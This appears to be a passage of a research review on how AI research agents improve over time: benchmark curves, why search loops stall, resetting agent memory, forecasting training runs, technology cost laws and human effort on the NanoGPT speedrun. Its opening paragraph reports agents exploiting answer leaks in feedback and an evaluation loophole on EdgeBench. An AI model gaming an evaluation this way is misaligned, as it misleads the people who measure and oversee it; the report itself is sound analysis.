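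*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) classifies the fluid case as a leak through feedback and the NetHack case as a loophole in the evaluation. ByteDance Seed revised or removed the affected tasks, limited how often agents could submit, and made feedback less detailed where it revealed answers. The paper says these measures do not block every such strategy. Because each extra hour allows more submissions, any remaining exploit would make the curve rise with time, just as learning does.

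### Evidence from outside ByteDance

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from General Reasoning, a company that trains teams of agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) made 784 runs on 49 EdgeBench tasks with their own model and fitted the same curve. A single agent reached half of its ceiling after 0.30 hours. Teams with two or four hired specialists started more slowly because they spent time on hiring and planning, but they overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours. These hours are calculated running times, so they are not directly comparable with ByteDance Seed's clock times. The formula can therefore describe another model and other ways of organizing the work, but it was not tested on a different collection of tasks, because the runs reused ByteDance Seed's.

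Other benchmarks confirm that more time often helps, but they don't test the shape of the curve. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), agents designed electronic circuits, and extending the time from two hours to six raised the pass rate of five configurations by 14 to 20 percentage points, compared with average gains of 6 to 9 points on EdgeBench over the same period. The benefit also depended on the model's reasoning effort. In a separate comparison, the two highest effort settings gained 6 and 10 points after the second hour, while the three lower ones gained nothing. At the lowest setting, every run that still failed after six hours had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

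Longer runs did not produce better results in *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave nine agents open research problems from 15 scientific papers, with almost no scored feedback along the way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median running time, 19.5 hours, but met only 53% of the criteria specific to each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest, 2.9 hours, and met the most. The two agents also differ in ability, but even among runs by the same agent, the longer ones were no better. Running times were not assigned at random, and harder problems may take longer, so this doesn't prove that extra hours are useless, but it suggests that EdgeBench's curves depend on its frequent, informative feedback.

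The shape of an average curve can also depend on when agents quit. A finished run keeps its last score in the average while the clock continues, and Zheng and colleagues found that such runs accounted for 28% of the late flattening of AutoLab's curve. EdgeBench largely avoids this problem because it doesn't let agents stop. But Zheng and colleagues point out that it publishes only averages, not results for individual runs. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the three runs on a task differed, or test the theory's assumptions about midpoints and steepness on each run.

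## Why agent loops stall

An average curve can flatten because agents quit, but many runs flatten while the agent is still working and has budget left. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual pattern in a research system from the bank Morgan Stanley. One agent, the strategist, proposes experiments and keeps a file of lessons from them, while other agents write and run the code. Each run had a budget of 50 experiments on one of three tasks: speeding up GPU programs, training a small language model in 20 minutes, or forecasting road traffic. Results improved quickly over the first 10 to 15 experiments. By experiment 25 to 30, the best result was typically within 5% of its final value.

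The GPU programs leveled off first. Hogan and colleagues attribute this to clear measurements, which quickly show whether an idea works. Language-model training took longest to level off because competition for the GPUs shifted its score by about 0.05 bits per byte, making small improvements hard to recognize. This noise also makes plateaus hard to compare. Five GPT-5.2 runs with identical inputs ended between 0.964 and 1.020 bits per byte, a range about as wide as the noise, so they may have found equally good designs.

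On the traffic task, the strategist using Claude Opus 4.6 settled on one type of forecasting model after about ten experiments and spent the other 40 refining it. Fourteen of those 40 tried to correct or combine finished forecasts, with no meaningful gain. The strategist never tried iTransformer, the type that worked best for GPT-5.2. The narrow search still won the main comparison, with an error of 0.0214 against 0.0220, although Hogan and colleagues also mention a corrected iTransformer with an error of 0.0184. No one could have told from the flat curve alone whether a better type was available.

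### Discarding the history

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, attribute stalling to the history that an agent accumulates. They gave three setups the same budget: a single agent working in one continuous session, four agents that split the money and worked separately, and a team of four agents that could read one another's designs and scores. Three times during each of the team's runs, the software deleted every conversation and every design except the team's best, and four new sessions started from that design.

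The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs per setup.

| Task | Budget | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, a contest problem about completing rectangles (thousands of points) | $20 | 795 ± 210 | 964 ± 57 | 1,103 ± 50 |
| Program for a simulated processor (clock cycles, lower is better) | $40 | 1,426 ± 197 | 1,220 ± 44 | 1,097 ± 18 |
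| Route puzzle on a grid (points) | $20 | 64.0 ± 6.2 | 70.2 ± 1.1 | 80.8 ± 2.9 |
| Autoresearch (bits per byte, lower is better) | $20 | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.980 ± 0.001 | 0.961 ± 0.012 |

The team did best on every task, but the scores don't show how much of its lead came from forgetting, because only the team could also share designs. On the route puzzle, it was already 13% ahead of the separate agents before it first forgot anything, and it finished 15% ahead. All the agents ran on one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each setup was run only three times, which is few given how much the results varied.

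The agents' behavior during these runs supports the explanation better. Their edits got smaller as a session went on. On AHC014, the single agent's edits started at around 100 lines and shrank to a few lines by the fourth dollar of spending. Before its first memory reset, the team's edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning per trial fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. After a reset, edits grew back to about 50 lines and then shrank again.

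On the processor task, the single agents often stopped proposing designs. Across the three runs, 532 of 763 turns ended without a new design, and these turns used two-thirds of the money. In all but one of these turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared a plateau. One agent announced at 1,710 cycles that it had reached the machine's practical limit. It later got down to 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077. In another session, an agent rejected a promising idea because of a mistaken estimate. It later corrected the estimate but still didn't try the idea because it seemed too complex and risky.

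Smaller edits could simply mean that a better program needs fewer changes. To separate the two explanations, Tan and colleagues took a stalled AHC014 run from each setup and extended it by 30 trials per agent in two ways. In one version the agents kept their sessions and designs, and in the other they kept only the best design.

| Setup | Gain when continuing | Gain after forgetting | Cost of continuing | Cost after forgetting |
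|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% ± 0.2% | 4.5% ± 2.1% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% ± 1.5% | 7.0% ± 3.3% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% ± 1.3% | 9.2% ± 6.9% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Over each agent's first ten trials, the median edit was 40 lines when the agent had forgotten its history and 6 lines when it had not. Both versions started from the same best program, so the program's quality cannot explain the difference. Forgetting also took less compute, because an agent that continues has to reread a long history at every turn.

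The gains are less certain. Forgetting gave the team an advantage of 7.8 percentage points, which is less than twice the standard error of about 4 points. Each setup had only one stalled starting point, and all three were on the same task. The result is more convincing because forgetting did better in every setup. The test doesn't support Tan and colleagues' further conclusion that forgetting works best in a team. The separate agents started from a higher score, and after forgetting they averaged about 1,053,000 points, compared with about 1,040,000 for the team.

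### Restarting from nothing or from the best design

These results can be reconciled with *EdgeBench*, where continuous work beat repeated restarts. A restarted agent in *EdgeBench* began with only the task, whereas an agent that forgets begins with the best program so far, which still contains most of the changes that helped.

Restarting from scratch is a poor choice even when a run has stalled. In replays of AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that after a run had gone 30% of its time budget without improving, letting it continue beat giving the same time to a fresh run by 6.2 points out of 100. The comparison somewhat favored the fresh run, because it was credited with the old run's score if that was higher.

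Forgetting discards the record of what failed, so a new session may repeat old mistakes. It is unclear how much this hurts results. Hogan and colleagues tested their system once without its file of lessons, but the test gives no evidence that the file helped. The language-model score worsened from 0.970 to 0.994 without the file, but 0.994 is also the average of their five runs with it.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tests a milder version that clears the conversation but keeps all the files. At about one-third and two-thirds of the budget, four new sessions start from copies of the current files. After a short time, only the session with the best score continues. On 13 tasks, with results rescaled to a 0–1 range, this method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single run with the same budget and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs.

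On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. The single run scored 0.45, clearing the conversation alone raised this to 0.55, and branching alone raised it to 0.57. Doing both gave 0.71. The agents ran on OpenAI models, so the benefit of a fresh conversation isn't limited to the DeepSeek model that Tan and colleagues used. The benefit didn't appear on every task, though. On a code-breaking task, the uninterrupted run had the best average, with 155 points against 145.

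### Searches that stay in one region

Cai and colleagues think a fresh conversation helps because a long run gets stuck on one family of ideas. Eight runs of the same agent on one problem leveled off at scores between 68 and 100, and using much more computing power did not close the gaps. To see where each run was searching, Cai and colleagues had a language model read three programs at a time and judge which two took the more similar approach. They used these judgments to make a map of the programs, which predicted 85% of the judgments they had held back, compared with 50% for guessing. Programs from the same run mostly stayed in one part of the map.

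In one run on a shape-packing problem, three of the four fresh sessions stayed where they had started. The fourth moved to a different part of the map with its first submission, a jump of 43 times the typical step. No uninterrupted run jumped more than 4.4 times that step after the first quarter of its budget. The run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for uninterrupted runs. Cai and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the method, and the map depends on how a language model rates similarity. Still, the case shows that clearing the conversation gives an agent a chance to leave a region but doesn't force it to.

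### Letting the agent revise its search

In the methods of Tan and Cai, people decide how and when to interrupt the search. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang et al., 2026) leaves such decisions to the agent. Between batches of trials, the agent can rewrite the rules for choosing which earlier design to build on and which designs to keep. It can also write diagnostic tools and change its instructions to the worker agents that produce new designs. It cannot change the official scoring program or the budget of at most 100 trials.

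The agent revised its procedure in all 21 runs, and the first revision came after a median of four trials. In 14 runs, at least 70% of the total gain came after the first revision, and the median share across all runs was 94%. In seven runs, nothing the agent tried before the first revision improved on the starting program.

This timing is weak evidence that the revisions caused the gains. If the first revision comes after four of 100 trials and gains come at a steady rate, 96% of them will follow it even if revising does nothing. Most search curves rise fastest at the start, so the right baseline may be lower, but nobody ran the same agent with revisions switched off. Ahmed and colleagues had only one run per task, and they acknowledge that timing does not identify the cause. In some runs, most of the gain came before the first revision. On a circle-packing problem, the score rose from 0.96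 to 2.60 within three trials, and only 1% of the gain came after the first revision.

Individual runs provide more persuasive evidence. In one, seven of the first eight GPU programs failed, and the agent traced the failures to how the testing software handled an indented line of code. Avoiding the problem led to a program 16 times faster than the standard one. In the circle-packing run, the best score had barely moved for 17 trials when the agent noticed that its workers could not reproduce the best arrangement from the code alone. It gave them the coordinates as data, and the score rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353. Revisions can also cause a stall. In one run, the agent's new rule for keeping designs was accidentally reversed, so it kept the five weakest. The winning design descended from one that the agent recovered when it fixed the mistake.

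Ahmed and colleagues also compared Organon with EvoX, which adapts its search strategy within narrower limits. With the same main language model and trial budget, Organon scored higher on all ten programming-contest problems and averaged 2,479 points against 2,056. This is better evidence that the system as a whole works, but the two systems differ in more than how much they can revise themselves.

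### Late gains that recover old ground

Even a score that is still rising late in a run may not mean new progress. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had agents write programs that play games without help from a language model, and later tested every saved version on games the agents had never seen. On one task, a dungeon game with 80 hidden test games, the strongest models' average score reached 90% of its final level within the first 25–40% of a session and stayed there.

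Huang and Xiao looked at which test games each new version won that the previous one had lost. Early in a session, between 13% and 90% of these were games that no earlier version had won, depending on the model. By the final third, the share was essentially zero in all 21 combinations of model and reasoning effort. A late rise from 70 wins to 74 would therefore usually mean that the agent had won back games it had lost through its own edits. The rate of losses also fell over time, so the agents were trading wins and losses within a shrinking group of difficult games rather than breaking their programs more often.

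Agents may stall partly because they keep testing on the same games. In 65 of the 91 sessions on this game that agents ended themselves, the final check used only test games the agent had already tried. Huang and Xiao paused sessions by Claude Fable 5 and continued each in two copies, one with its old test games and one with new ones. Nine of the twelve pairs finished, and in all nine the copy with new games produced the better program, by 12.4 percentage points on average. The same change made no clear difference for Claude Opus 5, whose programs were mostly at the maximum score already, or for Claude Sonnet 5, which often did not use the test games it was given.

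### Three causes of a plateau

A flat learning curve can have at least three causes. The task may be near its ceiling, so no search could gain much. The search may be stuck in one region while better designs exist elsewhere. Or the agent may lack an idea or skill that the next improvement requires. A single run is not enough to distinguish these causes, but several runs and an outside comparison often are.

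| Cause | Other runs by the same agent | Fresh sessions from the best design | A stronger model, another method or a human hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | End at about the same score | Gain little | Gains little |
| Stuck in one region | End at different scores | Some gain a lot | May gain |
| Missing idea or skill | End at about the same score | Gain little | Gains a lot |

In the Organon experiments, Organon and three other search methods all finished at exactly 26.2560 on a task about placing AI models on computers, which suggests that this is the highest possible score. A shared weakness could in principle also stop all four methods at the same point, and only a proof that no higher score is possible would rule out that possibility.

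The eight runs that ended between 68 and 100 suggest that searches got stuck in one region, since the same agent could do better than most of them did. Huang and Xiao report a more extreme case. One agent spent about 190 hours on a program for the strategy game Civilization, writing and playing some 300 versions. The final version won none of its 16 test games, while two other sessions with the same model and settings won 12 and 16.

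The clearest example of a loop stalling because the model lacks an idea or skill involves the hardest computer opponent in StarCraft II. Every program written by Claude Fable 5 lost all its games against this opponent. Three programs written by the newer GPT-6 Astra played 16 games each and won 16, 5 and 12. The older model's programs all scored the same, even though much higher scores were possible.

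Runs can agree because a task is trivial or because it is hopeless, so an outside comparison is needed to tell which. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with a logic puzzle of adjustable difficulty. Three small language models tried to satisfy as many conditions as possible in puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. Results varied most between runs when a model closed about half the gap between random guessing and a strong conventional solver, and barely varied at either extreme of difficulty.

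Agreement between runs also means less when they share a starting point. The five GPT-5.2 runs in Hogan and colleagues' test all ended near 1.0 bits per byte, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758 on the same task. The two models' best designs differed in an important choice. GPT-5.2 fed its small model text one byte at a time, and Opus used word fragments averaging more than five bytes. GPT-5.2 may have lacked the idea of using word fragments, but all five of its runs also started from the same notes, which mentioned an advantage of working in bytes. Those notes may have kept all five runs on similar byte-based designs.

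Shrinking gains are another unreliable sign that a run has reached its ceiling. On AHC014, the team that forgets gained 11.2% after its first reset, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. Tan and colleagues attribute this decline to the team approaching the task's limit. Yet the best of the three runs finished at 1,145,000 points and the other two averaged about 1,082,000, so those two still had at least 6% to gain. Zheng and colleagues found that such gaps between runs help predict the size of the next improvement. In their AutoLab data, when a run was 10 points behind other runs by the same model, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on average. How long the run had gone without improving had no detectable effect on that size.

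The difference between a stuck search and a missing idea is how likely the model is to propose the idea. In the shape-packing example, one fresh session in four found the better region, so a few more sessions would probably have been enough to find it again. In Yeow and colleagues' catalyst experiment, only two of GPT-5.1's 320 proposals used the chemists' winning combination. At that rate, it takes about 110 proposals to have an even chance of seeing the combination at least once. The model could propose the combination, but a laboratory that tests 16 recipes at a time could easily spend its whole budget without trying it.

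## Predicting the rest of a learning curve

If experimenters could tell early how a search will end, they would know whether the remaining trials are worth running. Forecasters face the same problem with each model that an autoresearch agent trains, and with technologies that improve over decades. In all three cases, they must extend a curve beyond the data, and the early data usually fit more than one curve.

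### Two curves with the same beginning

Suppose a language model's loss is 4.0 after 5% of its training, 3.6 after 10% and 3.3 after 20%. A power law and an exponential can both fit these points exactly. The power law approaches a floor of 2.4, with the gap shrinking by a quarter each time training time doubles, while the exponential approaches a floor of 3.2, with the gap halving with every further 5% of training.

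| Training completed | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 15% | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| 20% | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 40% | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| 80% | 2.91 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 2.86 | 3.20 |

Between 5% and 20% of training, the curves differ by at most about 0.015, which a little noise would hide. By the end of training, they are 0.34 apart. Averaging the two forecasts gives 3.03, which is wrong by 0.17 whichever curve is right. Repeating the last value, 3.3, would be wrong by 0.10 if the exponential is right and by 0.44 if the power law is.

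### Single training runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such forecasts with TEA LEAVES, a benchmark built from 682 real training runs of language models. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a curve and predicts its value at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the budget. Language models acting as forecasters also receive the run's settings, a description and excerpts of the training code.

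For each training run, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's average error by the error from repeating the last observed value. They take the geometric mean of these ratios and subtract it from 1 to get a skill score. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one as accurate as repeating the last value scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. A skill score of 0.66 means that the forecast's typical error is about a third of the error from repeating the last value.

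| Training runs | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning losses | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

LC-PFN is a neural network trained on synthetic examples to extend curves, and it receives no information about the experiment. On smooth losses, the two language models' lead over it is within the statistical uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 did better, at 0.71, when it was given only the curve. In one group of fine-tuning runs, the settings included the number of passes the model would make over its data. Given this number, Claude Opus 5 predicted that the model would memorize the data, and its predicted improvement was typically 2.7 times the actual one.

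Rewards are harder to predict because their noise can be as large as their trend. The language models' knowledge of training helped more with rewards, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15 because it predicted that they would keep rising. The publicly shared runs have sparser logs, so each early average uses a median of seven measurements, compared with 59 in the other sets.

The choice of curve also matters. On the losses, a power law fitted to the early data scored 0.44. A blend of power-law, exponential and log-linear fits, weighted by how well each matched the early data, scored 0.40. On 129 later training runs, the blend scored 0.59, while the best smooth curve fitted to each complete run scored 0.90. So a suitable curve usually exists, but the first 20% of the data is not enough to identify it.

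Other training runs can supply some of the missing information. When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs, its error in predicting losses fell by 39%. In the example above, one finished run with similar settings might show whether the loss levels off near 3.2 or keeps falling.

Failures are the hardest outcome to predict. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 failed training runs, such as those where the loss jumped and never recovered, with 200 healthy ones. At 2% of the budget before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 10% of the budget before the failure, they did so 61% and 67% of the time, respectively.

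In a more realistic test, each monitor could raise a false alarm on one healthy run in five. Decision trees using statistics of the curve caught 41% of the failures, and the language models caught 22% to 36%. A simple threshold caught 51%, but it used the same measurement that defined many of the failures. The trees saved an average of 20% of the budget on each failing run, but their false alarms cut an average of 17% from each healthy run. The test had two healthy runs for every failing one, so the trees would stop more useful training than wasted training.

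### Deciding which runs to continue

A forecaster that predicts exact values poorly can still help a researcher who only needs to know which run will end best. Zhao and colleagues tested this on ten finished pretraining sweeps, sets of training runs that differ in settings such as the learning rate. They replayed the 85 runs up to 20% of their budgets and continued only the most promising ones. They aimed to end, on average, with a final loss that exceeded the sweep's best by no more than 1% of the gap between its best and worst runs.

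If n runs have equal budgets, continuing m of them uses 0.2 + 0.8m/n of the full budget. With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, continuing one run per sweep was enough. A researcher who kept the runs that were currently leading would have needed to continue a quarter of the runs in one project's sweeps and half in the other's.

| Project | Budget using forecasts | Budget keeping current leaders | Saving |
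|---|---|---|---|
| Marin (6 sweeps) | 29.3% | 44.1% | 33.5% |
| DCLM (4 sweeps) | 36.2% | 63.1% | 42.6% |

These savings are promising but fragile. On the Marin sweeps, the forecasts only just met the target, at 1.0%, and the comparison only allowed continuing one run, a quarter of the runs or half of them. When both methods continued a quarter of the runs in all 33 sweeps, which included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts did better than picking the current leaders in one sweep, tied in 30 and did worse in two.

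A higher skill score doesn't guarantee a better decision. Claude Opus 5 had more skill than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Marin sweeps, 0.80 against 0.75, but the single run it chose finished 19% of the range away from the best run. An error shared by every run in a sweep lowers the skill score without changing how the runs rank, while a small error in the predicted gap between the top two can lead the researcher to stop the run that would have finished best.

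Forecasts have a clearer advantage when something will change after the early data end. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the model at step 150 of 500. At step 100, the change had not yet taken effect, and choosing the model that was ahead was right for 46% of pairs that differed only in this change. Both language models chose correctly in all 36 pairs when given a description of the change.

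That test had a loophole, because the change always made the result worse, so a second set of 72 runs included a change that helped. GPT-5.6 Sol again got all 36 pairs right and Claude Opus 5 got 35, while both were near chance without the descriptions. The effects were large and involved only one mechanism, so small or unfamiliar changes may be much harder to judge. Still, an autoresearch agent always has this kind of information, because it writes each change itself.

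### The progress of research agents

Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to the best-so-far scores of research agents, using runs from 13 public sources. Forecasters saw between 5% and 20% of one agent's run. Across the eight sources that publish every evaluation and enter the main total, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11, Claude Opus 5 −0.05 and LC-PFN −0.08. None of these scores differs clearly from zero, the score for repeating the last value. Results varied widely by source. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.25 on a set of 12-hour coding runs and −0.89 on AlgoTune, where agents with a budget of one dollar try to speed up numerical programs.

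An agent's best-so-far score typically stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, so repeating the last value is a hard forecast to beat. Suppose a run scores 50 after 20% of its budget and gains 10 points in a single jump just before the 90% mark. If forecasts are checked at every further 10% of the budget, repeating the last value is wrong at only two of the eight checkpoints, for an average error of 2.5 points. A forecast that predicts the final gain exactly but spreads it evenly over the remaining budget has an average error of 3.4 points, which gives it a skill of −0.38 relative to repeating the last value.

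The forecaster usually doesn't know whether a jump will come. If the chance of a 10-point jump is 40%, the expected gain is 4 points. For a single run, predicting a gain of 4 gives an average error of 4.8, while predicting no gain gives an average error of 4. For the average of 20 independent runs, predicting 4 is much better than predicting no gain, because the average gain will be about 4 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.1.

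The language models often predicted gains in cases where the best score never improved again. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a noticeable gain in 81% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 in 85%. The skill score leaves these cases out because it divides by the error of the last-value forecast, which is zero here. The models' record on single runs is therefore worse than their skill scores indicate.

Forecasts improved when the models were given all the runs on a task together. On 100 tasks from six sources, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33 and 0.34, about the same as a simple statistical method. They were better at ranking tasks by how much the median would still rise. The rank correlation between forecast and actual gains was 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.54 for the best of the simpler methods. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation was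 lower when it was given fewer runs per task, at 0.42 with two runs and 0.63 with eight.

The correlation fell to −0.15 when GPT-5.6 Sol had only a description of the task, so the ranking came from the curves. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that gaps between runs help predict the next improvement. ByteDance Seed's accurate forecasts on *EdgeBench* were also for averages over many tasks.

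An operator could use such a ranking to decide which tasks to give more agent runs. It is less useful for predicting the best result, because neither language model clearly improved on the assumption that the best score on each task would stay the same. The lead over simpler methods is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues did not test it directly and 85 of the 100 tasks came from two sources. When forecasters saw only 10% of each run, a method based on decision trees did about as well as Claude Opus 5.

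### Whole technologies

Economists and physicists have tested forecasts over much longer periods by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six laws by hindcasting the unit costs of 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with records of 10 to 39 years.

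| Law | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright with a one-year delay | Earlier cumulative output | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Nearly as good, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Annual output | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative output | Worse over long periods |
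| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative output | Good fit to the past, erratic forecasts |

Moore's law here means that cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate that differs between technologies. Wright's law is the power law from aircraft production. The two laws that combined variables did poorly over long periods, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An extra variable makes a formula more flexible, so it also fits chance patterns in past data that don't recur.

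Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents (a factor of two either way). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents (a factor of about five).

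Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain this growth by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

E² = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which the forecast repeats every year. The table gives the typical error in multiples of K.

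| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

From 34 years of solar module prices, Farmer and Lafond estimate a trend of about −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. A ten-year forecast would therefore put the price at about 37% of its starting level, with a typical error of a factor of 1.7. They tested the method with several thousand hindcasts on 53 technologies, and the errors grew as expected once the method allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

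However, these hindcasts relied partly on information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs showed no significant fall over the full record.

### Why Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to separate

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law in hindcasts for 51 technologies, even though the Wright's law forecasts had the advantage of using the true future output.

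The reason is that output usually grows exponentially too. Let cost fall as e^(−μt) and cumulative output q grow as e^(rt). Then t = (ln q)/r, apart from a constant, and substituting this into the first formula gives

cost ∝ q^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of μ/r. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate μ = 0.121 and r = 0.318, which gives an exponent of 0.38, the same as fitting Wright's law directly. Cumulative output doubled about every 2.2 years, so a fall of 23% per doubling and a fall of 11% per year describe the same history.

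Swings in annual output rarely help distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law, because cumulative output smooths them over many years. When output grows by about 10% a year, Lafond and colleagues' formula implies that the growth rate of cumulative output varies less than a quarter as much as that of annual output. Only a large or lasting change in growth would make the two laws' predictions clearly different. If cumulative solar output began to grow twice as fast, Moore's law would still predict a price at 30% of its starting level after ten years, while Wright's law would predict 9%.

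Better forecasts from Wright's law would not prove that production lowers costs, since falling prices also lead people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues also cite evidence against Wright's law, including technologies that improved considerably before production had grown much.

Design loops are easier to test because the operator controls the number of trials. Changing the number of trials per hour partway through would show whether progress depends on trials or on time.

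## Agents and human experts on the same optimization problem

A laboratory choosing between an agent and an engineer to improve a program needs to compare their learning curves on the same problem at equal cost. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, agents did better than human experts at small budgets and worse at large ones. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, notes that PaperBench, a benchmark from 2025, shows the same pattern.

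The tests have become more realistic since then. RE-Bench's spending curves left out the cost of computing for experiments, which can make up most of an agent's bill. Newer tests include this cost, let agents work for days, and start from programs that people have already spent years improving, so textbook fixes no longer help. The agents have improved too, and the best run described below was still improving its score after more than a week.

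### The NanoGPT speedrun

A test of this kind needs a problem with a long record of human work, such as the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. They may change the architecture, the training schedule, the low-level code or the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights). Karpathy's autoresearch agent borrowed ideas from the contest's code, modded-nanogpt.

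Training took 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By April 2026, 38 contributors had set 82 records and cut the time to under 90 seconds. Progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time reached three minutes by January 2025, stayed close to that until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

With the help of a coding agent, METR sorted the first 77 records by the depth of the idea behind each one.

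| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | A changed setting or simple use of a library | Lowering a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15 |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | A novel idea or an unexpected transfer from another field | Feeding hashed pairs of tokens into every layer |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

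Together, these records made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. However, the speedup measured in the contest understates the value of a breakthrough. Developers now use Muon to train far larger models, such as Kimi K2, whereas a setting tuned for this small model may be useless elsewhere.

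METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported unchanged from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. The steep early part of the curve therefore mostly shows contestants catching up with published research. The later part is better evidence of how much effort original improvements take.

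Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI system and a person. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 1.3% for a system called Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for the Aster system. The fourth system, Station, found that compiled code was silently ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records are no deeper, and four cases are too few to show a difference between AI and human contributions. It is also unknown how much human guidance and computing the systems used and how many attempts failed.

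### What people spend on a 1% improvement

METR estimated the human effort by interviewing two of the contest's most prolific contributors about how long six of their records had taken. The last column shows the hours divided by the gain.

| Record | Main work | Gain | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Exploring how the model's attention behaves | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | Tuning a method from a paper | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
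| 43 | Tuning a one-line change from a paper | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | Reading about batch size, then experimenting | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | Reworking and tuning an old idea | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | Trying about 30 ideas, of which one worked | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The time a single record takes is hard to predict, since the slowest 1% took 14 times as long as the fastest. Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once an idea worked, they could usually finish it quickly.

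Six records are a small sample, so METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record. The model read the code changes, discussion and timing logs, and separately estimated the hours spent on research, programming and experimentation. The prompt included a warning that a short edit can follow weeks of failed attempts. The model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%.

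The judge's total was 37% too low on the six records with human figures, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which raises 10 hours to about 16. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 per 1%. The whole contest, from the first record to the 82nd, would have taken about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

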